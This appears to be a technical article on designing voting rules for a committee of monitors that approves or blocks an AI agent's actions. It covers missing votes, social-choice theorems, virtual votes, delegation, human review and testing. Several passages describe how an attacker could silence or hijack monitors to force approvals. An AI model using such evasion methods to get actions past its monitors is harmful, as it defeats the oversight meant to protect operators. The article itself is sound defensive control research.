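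Bhatt and colleagues tested a simplified version of the rule on referendums at Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on matters such as treasury spending. They set the parameters using the first half of the referendums and applied the rule to the second. With a 2% error tolerance, it decided the median referendum on day 11 of a 28-day voting period, 15 days earlier than the existing procedure. Its decision differed from the procedure's result at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases. The test measures agreement with the eventual vote, not whether the decisions were good. Two of the three researchers work at Parity Technologies, which develops Polkadot's software.

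The model assumes that how long a monitor takes to vote doesn't depend on how it votes. In the database case, the last row of the table gives a 21% chance that both missing monitors would vote to block. The true chance was higher if monitors that find a problem take longer to answer. Acting early on three quick approvals would carry the same risk.

The gateway can still benefit from counting participants without letting turnout decide the outcome. It can require a minimum number of approvals to run the action, and respond to low turnout by waiting or calling for help while time remains. A monitor then gains at most a delay by staying silent.

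### Four outcomes and Moulin's theorem

Suppose the gateway can allow an action, allow it with changes, send it to a person outside the committee, or block it, and each monitor ranks these four outcomes. A voting rule meets the participation criterion if a monitor that submits its true ranking never gets an outcome it ranks below the one it would get by submitting nothing.

A natural way to extend majority rule to more than two outcomes is to compare them in pairs. The Condorcet winner is the outcome that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. There may be no Condorcet winner, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Condorcet-consistent rules differ in what they do in such cases.

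In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies the participation criterion when there are at least four options and at least 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters showed that this holds from 12 voters on, and that with four options some Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies the criterion for up to 11 voters.

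The proof starts from a set of rankings with no Condorcet winner, where the rule may choose any option. For each option the rule could choose, the proof adds or removes voters in steps. The participation criterion requires that voters who join don't end up worse off and that voters who leave don't gain, which limits how the result can change at each step. But each sequence of steps ends with a Condorcet winner that the criterion prevents the rule from choosing.

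To find the bound, Brandt and colleagues translated both requirements into logical formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once. For 12 voters, the solver showed that no rule meets both requirements, and the researchers extracted a proof short enough for a person to check. For 11 voters, it produced a rule that meets both, as a table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible set of head-to-head margins.

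Some Condorcet-consistent rules fail the criterion with seven monitors, even though seven is below the limit. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. With four options, it can satisfy the criterion for up to six voters, given suitable tie-breaking, but not for seven. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences and picks the option at the top. It fails with four or more voters. The solver's table would work for seven monitors, but it would be harder for a reviewer to read through than the 120 cases of a yes-or-no rule.

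Removing one outcome is simpler. Moulin showed that with three options, maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies the criterion for any number of voters. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) proved in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that every Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids the paradox with three options is a version of maximin, provided that duplicating the whole electorate does not change the rule's result.

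### Scoring rules and the single transferable vote

A committee that keeps four outcomes can give up Condorcet consistency and use a scoring rule. Under the Borda rule, for example, each monitor gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last, and the outcome with the most points wins.

Scoring rules satisfy the participation criterion. Suppose "send to a person" would win without a certain monitor's vote. When the monitor votes, it gives "send to a person" more points than any outcome it ranks lower, so none of those can overtake it. The result either stays the same or changes to an outcome the monitor ranks higher.

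However, a scoring rule can overrule a majority. Suppose four monitors rank blocking the action first and sending it to a person second, while three rank sending it to a person first and blocking it last. Under the Borda rule, blocking gets 12 points and sending gets 17, so the action goes to a person even though four of the seven monitors preferred to block it.

The single transferable vote avoids that result but fails the participation criterion. It counts first choices, eliminates the outcome with the fewest, transfers the votes of the monitors who chose it to their next choices, and repeats until one outcome is left. Suppose ties always favour the more cautious outcome and the monitors vote as follows.

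| Monitors | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | block, send to a person, allow with changes, allow |
| 2 | send to a person, allow with changes, allow, block |
| 3 | allow, allow with changes, send to a person, block |

1. "Allow with changes" has no first choices and drops out.
2. "Block" and "send to a person" are tied for last with two votes each. The tie rule keeps "block", so "send to a person" drops out and its two votes go to "allow".
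3. "Allow" beats "block" by five to two, and the action runs.

Now suppose one of the two monitors that ranked "block" first stays silent. "Block" has only one vote and drops out, and that vote goes to "send to a person". The final count is three to three, and the tie rule sends the action to a person. If the silent monitor had voted to block the action, its vote would have caused the gateway to allow it.

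The rule fails because an extra vote can change which outcome drops out first, and so where other monitors' votes go. This example depends on ties, but *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) shows that other examples do not. Mohsin simulated elections in which the options lie along a line, as these four outcomes do from least to most cautious. With ten voters and four options, some group could have gained by staying away in 3.3% of elections under one method of drawing the voters' rankings and in 17.7% under another. With 100 voters and nine options, the figure under the second method was 95.1%. Voters at the ends of the line were especially likely to gain, and on a committee these include the monitors that most want to block the action.

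### Taking the median of ordered outcomes

When the outcomes can be ordered from least to most cautious, the gateway does not need full rankings. Each monitor names its preferred outcome, and the gateway sorts the answers in that order and picks the middle one. If the number of answers is even, the gateway picks the more cautious of the middle two.

This median rule satisfies the participation criterion if the monitors' preferences are single-peaked, which means that on either side of its favourite outcome, a monitor ranks outcomes lower the further away they are. Removing a monitor's vote either leaves the median where it is or moves it further from that vote, so the monitor cannot gain by staying away. With single-peaked preferences, no other outcome can beat the median head to head. Mohsin uses this fact to explain why Condorcet-consistent rules are safe here, even against groups that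 stay away together. Moulin's theorem does not apply because its proof needs rankings that are not single-peaked.

In the single transferable vote example, the seven first choices are, in order, three for "allow", two for "send to a person" and two for "block". The fourth is "send to a person", so the median rule sends the action to a person when everyone votes.

Suppose the monitors in the database case can also choose among the four outcomes. The first choice of monitor 6, the rule-based checker, is to make a backup before any deletion, and monitor 3's is to ask the team that owns the database.

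| Monitor | Preferred outcome | Answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | yes |
| 2 | allow | yes |
| 6 | allow with changes | yes |
| 3 | send to a person | yes |
| 7 | block | yes |
| 4 | block | no |
| 5 | block | no |

With all seven votes, the fourth answer would be "send to a person". With only five, the third is "allow with changes", so the gateway makes a backup and then deletes the database. The two missing votes still make the result less cautious, but they move it by one step instead of changing it from block to run, and the company can restore its data from the backup.

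None of the five monitors could have brought the result closer to its own vote by staying silent. Without monitor 7, the middle two of the remaining four votes are "allow" and "allow with changes". The gateway takes the more cautious one, so the result is still "allow with changes". Without monitor 1, the middle two are "allow with changes" and "send to a person", so the result moves further from monitor 1's vote. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If monitor 3 voted to block in order to pull the result towards "send to a person", the median wouldn't change, because monitor 3's vote is already on the cautious side of it, whereas an average of numerical scores would.

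Like any rule that drops missing votes, the median rule still needs a way to handle low turnout. A participation quorum would bring the paradox back, but counting each missing vote as a vote to block, a method described in the next section, does not. In this example, counting missing votes that way would send the deletion to a person, as full turnout would.

The designer also has to check that the monitors' preferences fit the assumed order of outcomes. A monitor might want to block an action but prefer "allow with changes" to "send to a person", because it expects a busy reviewer to approve anything. Suppose this monitor votes to block, another is offline, and of the other five, one votes to allow, two to allow with changes, and two to send to a person. The result is "send to a person", but if this monitor stays silent, the result is "allow with changes", which it prefers. Only 8 of the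 24 possible rankings of four outcomes are single-peaked in a given order, so asking the monitors for full rankings on a set of test actions would soon show whether the assumption is reasonable. If it isn't, the designer can change what an outcome involves, for example by sending actions only to reviewers who have time to investigate them, or reduce the choice to three outcomes and use maximin.

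## Procedures that limit the effect of missing votes

No voting rule that takes votes into account can make missing votes harmless in every case. If replacing a vote with silence never changed the decision, we could silence all the monitors one at a time and the decision would stay the same. Every complete set of votes would therefore lead to the same decision as no votes at all, so the rule would ignore the votes.

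Guaranteeing that a missing vote will never change the decision is unworkable even if the guarantee covers only one missing vote. If monitor 3's silence must lead to the same decision as its vote to approve and as its vote to block, its vote never matters. The same argument applies to the other six monitors, so no monitor's vote can affect the decision.

Weaker guarantees are possible:

- Silence has the same effect as one named ballot. Under the sample rule, a silent monitor counts as a vote to block, so its silence makes no difference if it would have voted that way.
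- Silence can move the result only towards the status quo. Under the sample rule, a missing vote can stop an action that the full committee would have run, but cannot run one that it would have blocked. Simple majority lacks this property, as the database case showed.
- Up to m missing votes cannot change the result if the full vote would have been clear enough. The sample rule needs four approvals, so an action that six monitors would approve still runs if any two of them are silent.

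### Virtual votes for the status quo

Online communities that vote on proposals have both absent voters and sybils, which are fake or duplicate accounts. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes adding virtual votes for the status quo to the votes cast, then deciding by simple majority, with ties going to the status quo.

Safety and liveness here depend on what the honest voters want, including those who stayed away. In its strictest form, safety means that a proposal passes only if more than half of all honest voters favour it. Liveness means that the honest voters who take part can pass a proposal by all voting for it, even if every fake voter opposes it. The definitions used for monitors so far depend instead on whether the action is actually harmful.

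In their example, two of the five voters are fake and vote for the proposal. The other three are honest and oppose it, but only one of them votes, so the proposal passes two to one under simple majority. This result would be right only if two of the three honest voters changed their minds, so simple majority is only "2/3-safe" for this group. It is also "3-live", because outvoting the two fake voters would take three honest votes, three times as many as the honest voters cast.

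Two virtual votes for the status quo defeat the proposal by three to two. If the one honest participant favoured the proposal, it would pass by three to two against the wishes of the two absent voters. A third virtual vote would prevent that, but then no proposal could pass, because only three voters take part and ties go to the status quo.

The general result gives the conditions for avoiding this. With n voters, of whom s are fake and m are honest but absent:

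- The rule is safe if there are at least s + m virtual votes, one for each fake or absent voter.
- The rule is live if there are fewer than n − 2s − m virtual votes.
- Both are possible only if 3s + 2m < n.

Meir and colleagues state these conditions as shares of the population. In a small group, rounding can reduce the number of virtual votes needed for safety by one, which is why the example needed three instead of four.

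They also prove that no other rule can be both safe and live when 3s + 2m is at least n. For example, suppose an attacker controls one of seven monitors, two honest monitors are missing, and the gateway receives four approvals and one vote to block. If the attacker cast the vote to block, all four honest monitors that answered approve, so a live rule must run the action. But the attacker may instead have cast one of the approvals, and the two missing monitors may want to block. The six honest monitors are then split three to three, so a safe rule must not run the action. Because the gateway receives the same votes in both cases, no rule can meet both requirements.

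For the committee, the status quo is "do not run". The gateway can count the missing votes, so it can add one virtual vote to block for each of them, plus one for each of the s hijacked monitors the designer wants to tolerate. Approval then always requires more than (7 + s)/2 votes in favor, however many votes are missing.

| Hijacked monitors (s) | Approvals needed | Most missing votes the rule can tolerate and stay live |
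|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | no rule works | – |

With no hijacked monitors, this is the sample rule. In the database case, it adds two virtual votes to the two votes to block, so the deletion fails four to three. Protecting against even one hijacked monitor greatly reduces liveness, since the committee can then tolerate only one missing vote.

The analogy with fake voters holds for a monitor that an attacker controls, because the attacker chooses its vote and the gateway cannot distinguish it from an honest monitor. It also holds if someone registers the same monitor twice under different names, but not if an honest monitor makes a mistake. The theorem treats the choice of the honest majority as correct, so it offers no protection if most of the honest monitors rely on the same faulty inventory. That problem needs the approach to shared failures described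 earlier. The number of fakes is also easier to limit here, because only someone with access to the gateway's configuration can add a monitor, whereas anyone may be able to open an account in an online community.

If the absent voters are a random sample of the honest ones, the condition relaxes to 3s + m < n, because the voters who take part represent those who don't and the virtual votes need to cancel only the fakes. This result applies to large populations. In a committee of seven, one or two missing votes can reverse a close result by chance, and monitors that time out on hard cases are not a random sample.

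Virtual votes also work when the committee takes the median of ordered outcomes. Meir and colleagues prove that the same limits apply if safety means that the result lies between the status quo and the median of all honest voters. Virtual votes work less well with plurality voting, where the outcome with the most votes wins. With three options and more than 20% fake voters, no number of virtual votes makes plurality both safe and live, even if everybody votes. A rule that adopts a new option only with a large enough supermajority, and otherwise keeps the status quo, has the same limits as a two-option vote.

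### Deciding once missing votes cannot matter

A gateway does not always have to wait for the last vote. According to *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014), Konczak and Lang introduced the terms "possible winner" and "necessary winner" in 2005. An outcome is a possible winner if at least one way of filling in the missing votes makes it win, and a necessary winner if every way does. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) notes that there may be no necessary winner.

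With two outcomes and a fixed tie rule, one outcome is a necessary winner exactly when the other can no longer win. The table shows when this happens with seven monitors if "cannot assess" counts against running the action.

| Approvals needed | The action can run after | The gateway can block after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 approvals | 4 answers other than "approve" |
| 5 | 5 approvals | 3 answers other than "approve" |
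| 6 | 6 approvals | 2 answers other than "approve" |

Suppose four approvals from seven monitors are enough to allow an action, each monitor independently approves 95% of harmless actions, and response time doesn't depend on the verdict. The first four answers are then all approvals for 81% of harmless actions, and the first five settle the decision for 98%, so the two slowest monitors rarely delay harmless work. If each monitor flags 80% of harmful actions, the first five answers settle the decision for 74% of them.

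Acting at this point cannot contradict the full committee, whereas the quorum rule of Bhatt and colleagues accepts a small risk of doing so.

In the database case, three approvals and two blocks leave both outcomes possible. Under the sample rule, one more approval would allow the deletion, and two more blocks would stop it. If the gateway runs an action only when running it is a necessary winner, it blocks the deletion. Under a simple majority, this policy gives the same decisions as one virtual vote per missing monitor.

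Early approval is harder when a voter can veto or hold an action. If the human reviewer has a veto, the gateway cannot run the action on four approvals while the human is still reading. The same is true if a monitor can hold an action by reporting conflicting evidence. Running the action is a necessary winner only when no outstanding answer could stop or hold it. The gateway can block the action as soon as it receives a veto.

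The gateway should keep recording answers after it has decided. A designer needs the late answers to estimate how the slower monitors tend to vote, and a late objection may still arrive in time to interrupt a long operation.

With full rankings of many outcomes, the calculation can become difficult. *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard* (2016) examines how little information has to be missing for this to happen. With seven monitors and four outcomes, a program can try every way of completing two missing rankings, because there are only 24 × 24 = 576. Under the median rule, the five votes in the earlier example rule out "block" but leave "allow", "allow with changes" and "send to a person" possible. The gateway can then choose the most cautious outcome that is still possible.

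### Filling a gap in the committee

If the outcome is still open, the gateway can try to replace the missing vote. Each method takes time and introduces a new way to fail.

| Method | Added delay | New failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same monitor again | Up to another full time limit | The original cause persists, or a harmful action gets a second chance |
| Call a standby monitor | None if it starts with the others, otherwise its full answering time | It shares a model, provider or source of evidence with other monitors |
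| Draw a new committee at random | A full new vote | Someone who can cause silences can keep forcing new draws |
| Give the vote to the nearest active monitor | Almost none | One monitor's mistake counts several times |

Retries work best for brief network faults. If a monitor misses 3.3% of its votes and failures are independent, one retry reduces that to 0.11%. But during a provider outage, the retry will usually fail too. A retry can also make matters worse when a monitor is slow rather than broken. Monitors 4 and 5 were still searching the company's code at the deadline, and a new request would have made them start again. Extending their deadline would have been better.

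The gateway must not ask a monitor to vote again after receiving its verdict. If a monitor approves 20% of harmful actions and the gateway asks a second time whenever the monitor votes to block, the chance that a harmful action is approved rises to 36%, assuming the two answers are independent. Software that mistakes a readable block vote for an error would cause this accidentally.

A standby monitor has to use the same kind of evidence as the monitor it replaces, but it must not be vulnerable to whatever caused that monitor to fail. Suppose the gateway replaces monitor 4 with a standby that consults the inventory. Monitors 1, 2 and 6 have already approved the deletion because the inventory is faulty, and the standby adds the fourth approval. Under the sample rule, the database is then deleted, though it would have been kept if monitor 4's vote had stayed missing. A standby that searches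 the code would probably have found the programs that use the database, but it would be down in the same outage if it ran on the same provider as monitor 4.

The designer also has to decide which vote counts if the absent monitor answers after the gateway has called its standby. The simplest rule is that the standby's vote counts and the gateway only logs the late answer. If the gateway accepted whichever answer was an approval, the action would again get two chances to be approved. A standby that is more lenient than the monitor it replaces creates a similar problem, because an attacker who can silence the stricter monitor can choose to face the lenient one.

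Drawing a fresh committee from a larger pool makes it harder for an attacker to know which monitors to target. But an attacker who can silence enough monitors to void any vote that is going badly could force new draws until a committee approves. With the four-flag threshold and the error rates used earlier, a committee approves 3.3% of harmful actions, and the chance that at least one of ten independently drawn committees approves is 29%. The gateway should therefore limit the number of draws and carry over any votes to block from earlier ones. Replacing only the missing members reduces the risk further, because the votes already cast still count.

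### Delegating to the nearest active voter

Delegation has more theory behind it than the other methods. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies a large population in which only a few people are available to vote. Everyone else gives their vote to the available person whose position is closest to their own.

If positions lie on a line and the group takes the median, delegation never makes the result less accurate. With delegation, the result is always the position of the active voter closest to the median of the whole population, while without it the result may be the position of an active voter further away. For symmetric populations, as the number of active voters n grows, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n² with delegation, instead of 1/n. Simulations suggest the same for other populations.

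Delegation can make an average less accurate. Suppose the population is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the correct average is 0.5, and the three active voters are at 0.25, 0.25 and 1. Their plain average is 0.5, but weighting them by the votes delegated to them gives 0.53. For an evenly spread population, delegation still makes the average more accurate over many samples.

The results for delegation are less favourable when people vote on many yes-or-no issues. Cohensius and colleagues show that with enough issues, the voter who agrees most often with the majority of the population usually ends up with more than half of the votes, and so decides every issue alone. Whether this helps depends on how reliable the voters are. For seven active voters with error rates spread evenly between 0 and 66%, the paper's formulas give an average error rate of 8.3% for the best voter and 16.8% for a majority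 of the seven. If the error rates are spread between 0 and 20%, the best voter is wrong 2.5% of the time and the majority 0.27%. Delegation therefore does harm when the voters are individually reliable, as a designer hopes monitors will be.

The results were milder with real preferences, which the researchers took from approval ballots in the 2002 French presidential election, rankings of sushi and students' choices of courses. Voters who agreed more often with the majority received more weight, but no one became a dictator. Delegation reduced the error in every dataset, except with very small groups of active voters in the French data. That exception matters here because a committee of monitors is also a small group.

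In a single yes-or-no vote, delegating to someone who agrees with you has the same effect as voting yourself. Meir and colleagues point out that delegation therefore gives the same result as full turnout, provided each side has at least one active voter. In the database case, if monitors 4 and 5 delegated to monitor 3, the vote would be four to three for blocking, the same as with full turnout.

But this assumes that monitors 4 and 5 had already reached a decision. They had not finished their search, so the gateway would have to estimate which active monitor they were most likely to agree with. Past agreement is a poor guide because two monitors that each independently flag 5% of harmless actions agree on 90.5% of them, even if they use completely different evidence. If the gateway chose monitor 1 because that monitor usually agreed with monitors 4 and 5, the vote would be five to two for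 deleting the database.

Requiring a minimum level of agreement before a vote can move to a proxy does not solve the problem in general. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (2023) proves strong impossibility results for such a system, which hold unless the model is restricted further. Delegation also gives proxies more power, and *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) considers proxies that choose their declared positions with potential followers in mind. An attacker who controls one monitor could silence the monitors closest to it and collect their votes.

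More fundamentally, a proxy can represent an absent citizen because the citizen has a preference whether or not they vote. A monitor's verdict depends on evidence, however, and an unfinished code search provides none. Counting monitor 3's verdict three times does not add any. Retries and carefully matched standbys are therefore better than delegation for approve-or-block decisions.

### Sending an open decision to people

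If votes are still missing after these attempts, the gateway can refer the action to a person outside the committee, but it should do so only when the missing votes could change the decision. In the earlier example with 10% silence and a four-flag threshold, an operator whose agents propose 1,000 harmless actions a day would receive about 11 requests a day. With 3.3% silence, the operator would receive about one.

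Limiting the person's role this way also limits the harm from human error. Suppose a reviewer approves 24.2% of malicious actions, as the better-informed volunteers did in Hossain and colleagues' study, and makes errors independently of the monitors.

| What the person may decide | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|
| Nothing: missing votes count as blocks | 2.3% |
| Only decisions that the missing votes leave open | 4.2% |
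| Every action that the committee blocks | 26% |

In the last case, the person's judgement replaces the committee's. Reviewing open decisions lets through some of the harmless actions that missing votes would have blocked, with a much smaller drawback.

The request needs a deadline and a list of people to contact in order. If each person independently has a 70% chance of answering in time, a list of two gets an answer 91% of the time and a list of three 97%. When the list runs out, the gateway should apply the status quo, log that nobody answered, and tell the agent that the action did not run. Treating the last person's silence as approval would restore the fail-open default that the voting rule was meant to avoid.

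The reviewer also needs to know what is missing. In the database case, a useful message would state that monitors 4 and 5 had not finished the code search and that all three approvals relied on the inventory. It should go to a reviewer other than monitor 7, because monitor 7 has already voted.

#### Requiring two people

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

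The requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027, the date set by the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. Systems on the market or in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This is equivalent to a voting rule under which a motion to act needs two approvals. If either person refuses or never replies, the organisation is not allowed to act. The article needs no deadline because the default is inaction, however long a reply takes. It does not cover AI agents in general, but a gateway can use the same rule for irreversible actions.

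Two reviewers with the volunteers' error rate would both approve 5.9% of malicious actions if their mistakes were independent, and up to 24.2% if they made the same mistakes. Reviewers should therefore use separate evidence where possible, because two people who read the same faulty inventory are likely to make the same mistake.

Requiring two people to approve also makes it more likely that a missing answer will block harmless work. If each person has a 90% chance of answering in time, the chance that both do is only 81%. Adding a third person on call raises the chance that at least two answer to 97%. The third person should replace only someone who doesn't answer. If any two approvals out of three were enough, they could override a refusal, and the share of malicious actions approved would rise from 5.9% to 14.7% when all three answer.

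#### Who may override the committee

The same article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. For a gateway, any authorised person should be able to stop an action alone, because the usual harm is some lost work. Running an action that the committee has blocked should require two people.

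Neither of them should be the person waiting for the agent to finish, because someone with a deadline has a reason to approve the agent's next step. The Act is less strict. Its recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two verifiers to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system, which may be reasonable for checking whether two faces match.

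An override should also expire and cover only the exact command the reviewers saw. Suppose two people approve the deletion in the evening after confirming that no program uses the database, and the agent runs the command the next morning. Another team may have started using the database overnight. The gateway should repeat the traffic check just before the command runs, and request approval again if the result has changed.

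## Testing the committee

A designer can test a committee in four stages, using first the written rule, then recorded votes, then labelled test actions and finally live use. The rule comes first because a mistake in it distorts every later measurement.

### Enumerating the rule

Once a program has printed the rule's decision for each of the 120 possible sets of totals, a reviewer checks three things:

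- Every set of totals has exactly one decision.
- Changing any other ballot to an approval never changes "run" to "block". Zanolini expects this of every sensible approval rule.
- No monitor gets a result it prefers by staying away (the participation criterion).

Suppose a designer likes the two-flag rule but knows that two timeouts would make it block every harmless action. The designer writes: "If all seven monitors vote, the action needs six approvals. If any vote is missing, a majority of the votes cast decides, and a tie blocks the action." Abstentions and non-responses both count as missing votes, so a table with 36 cells covers all 120 sets of totals.

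| Approvals | 0 blocks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | block | block | block | block | block | block | block | block |
| 1 | run | block | block | block | block | block | block | |
| 2 | run | run | block | block | block | block | | |
| 3 | run | run | run | block | block | | | |
| 4 | run | run | **run** | block | | | | |
| 5 | run | run | **block** | | | | | |
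| 6 | run | run | | | | | | |
| 7 | run | | | | | | | |

Moving down one row replaces a missing vote with an approval, which should never change "run" to "block", and moving right one column replaces a missing vote with a block, which should never change "block" to "run". The rule fails at one step, in the column for two blocks. With four approvals and two blocks the action runs, but if the seventh monitor also approves, the gateway blocks it.

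The rule also gives an attacker a reason to silence monitors. A vote of five to two blocks the action, but the action runs if any one of the seven monitors goes silent. With the error rates used earlier, 0.037% of harmful actions run when every monitor answers, and 1.5% run when each monitor is silent 10% of the time.

Requiring the same number of approvals at every turnout fixes the problem. If that number is five, the rule passes all three checks, and a harmless action can still run with two votes missing. At a 10% silence rate, unsafe approvals fall from 1.5% to 0.29%, but false blocks rise from 2.3% to 6.8%.

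The third check also reveals a problem with holding an action whenever a monitor abstains because the evidence conflicts. If five monitors approve an action, another monitor can't stop it by voting to block, but can get it held by abstaining and reporting a conflict. The designer can remove this advantage by letting monitors attach such a report to any ballot, including a vote to block.

If the rule treats monitors differently, for example by giving one a veto, the program has to try all 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations of ballots instead of only the totals. This still takes very little time.

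### Replaying recorded votes with monitors removed

The next test uses a log of past decisions. A program marks one monitor's votes as missing, applies the rule again and counts the decisions that change. It repeats this for each of the seven monitors, each of the 21 pairs, and each group that shares a provider, model or source. Groups matter because a committee can have far fewer independent votes than members, as Kohli found.

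In this invented log, A is an approval, B is a vote to block, and a dash is a missing vote. The rule requires four approvals.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database | A | A | B | – | – | A | B | block |
| Change a password | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | run |
| Email a supplier | A | A | A | – | A | A | B | run |
| Open a firewall port | A | A | B | B | A | A | B | run |
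| Erase a backup | B | A | B | B | B | – | B | block |
| Merge code | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | run |
| Pay an invoice | – | A | A | A | – | A | B | run |
| Close an account | A | B | – | B | A | A | B | block |

The pivotal-silence rate is the share of all decisions in which the missing votes could have changed the result. Here it is two out of eight, or 25%. The database deletion and the account closure each had three approvals, and one more would have let them run. Three other decisions also had missing votes, but those votes could not have changed the results.

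The rate measures how often the default decides the outcome, whatever the default is. It would be the same under simple majority, because the two rules agree whenever all seven monitors vote.

The next table compares the four-approval rule, under which missing votes can only block actions, with a simple majority of the votes cast, where a tie blocks the action.

| Votes removed | Four approvals: newly blocked | Simple majority: newly blocked | Simple majority: newly run |
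|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitor 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitors 2 and 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 6 (inventory) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (code search) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 (one provider) | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The last row shows that an outage at the provider would stop all five actions that ran under the four-approval rule. The designer should spread the models over more providers before relying on that rule. Under simple majority, losing the human reviewer, monitor 7, lets the account closure go ahead.

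Removing one of seven voters leaves an even number, so the tie rule starts to matter. Shu tested this by reanalysing the seven-judge panel's votes as seven panels of six. If ties block the action, one changed vote can overturn a four-to-two decision to run it but not a four-to-two decision to block it, because the resulting three-to-three tie blocks the action.

Replays reuse the same votes, so running many of them does not enlarge the sample. Shu makes this point about 56 smaller panels drawn from the same seven judges. Decisions in which the removed monitor was already silent cannot be used to measure its effect. Jarmak similarly advises confirming that any component of an agent system took part in a task before using that task to measure the component's contribution.

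A replay tests the voting rule but not the gateway. To test the gateway, somebody should also disconnect real monitors on a test system, submit a harmless stand-in for a dangerous command, and confirm that a blocked command has no effect.

### Measuring errors with missing votes included

In the third stage, the committee judges test actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless, under the same voting rule, deadline and load as in live use. The gateway always either runs or blocks an action, so the tester can count unsafe approvals and false blocks without deciding how the silent monitors would have voted.

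Dropping every test case with a failed monitor call can make the committee look much better than it is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful actions. Every monitor answers on 900 of them, and the committee approves 9. At least one monitor times out on each of the other 100, and the committee approves 30. The true unsafe approval rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%, but after the incomplete cases are dropped it appears to be 9 in 900, or 1.0%.

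Evaluations of language-model judges often drop cases where a judge abstains or fails to respond. Rao and Callison-Burch leave abstentions and failed calls out of their denominators, so their tables cover slightly different sets of items. *AgentJudgeBench* excluded calls that still had no verdict after two retries. Some of those failures occurred on the longest outputs, which were too long or nearly too long for certain judges to process. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 9.7% of outputs had no label because the judging models failed, and smaller models tended to fail more often.

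A small share of missing scores can leave a larger share of responses incomplete. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), one judge failed to give 0.6% of its scores, which left 4.4% of the responses with at least one score missing. Missing scores were more common for some judges and for some of the qualities being assessed, and one judge missed more scores on longer prompts. Repeating the failed calls to the locally run judges with randomness turned off gave the same unusable output. Results based only on complete cases therefore describe only the responses that every judge could score.

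Medical researchers have the same problem with unreadable scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting inconclusive results in their own row and counting them as errors when calculating accuracy, an approach called "intention to diagnose". *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* used it for ChatGPT's inconclusive answers on 300 masses and also reported the results without them. How inconclusive results are handled can change a test's apparent strengths. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of heart scans and found that one way of handling unreadable scans lowered the estimated share of healthy patients correctly cleared, while another lowered the estimated share of disease detected.

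The same format works for a single monitor. These figures are invented.

| Monitor's answer | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 150 | 40 |
| Approve | 30 | 740 |
| Missing | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The monitor caught 150 of the 180 harmful actions it answered on, or 83%. The true figure lies between 75%, if it would have missed all the harmful actions it didn't answer on, and 85%, if it would have caught them all. The table also shows that the monitor gave no answer on 10% of harmful actions and 2.5% of harmless ones, so a missing answer is evidence that the action is harmful. Filling the gaps with the majority's verdict would lose this information and make the committee appear more unanimous than it was.

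Reporting missing answers without filling them in, as Zanolini does, also lets another designer recalculate the results under a different default. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) count invalid answers as errors and report the denominators. They retry only transport failures, at most three times, and record every attempt.

A consistency test needs to treat refusals separately from verdicts. *JudgeSense* points out that a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent if "refused" counted as a verdict. The benchmark compares judges on the items they all answered, and also reports a figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

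### How many trials a rare-error claim needs

Suppose a committee approves none of n harmful test actions. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n on the error rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the "rule of three".

| Claim about unsafe approvals | Harmful test actions needed, with no failures |
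|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 |
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Below 0.037% (the two-flag rule, if errors are independent) | about 8,100 |

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used this rule to plan a drug study. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. The approximation is for samples above 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. Zanolini's limits, 31% for no failures in 10 trials and 1.2% for none in 320, are slightly higher than the rule's because they come from two-sided intervals.

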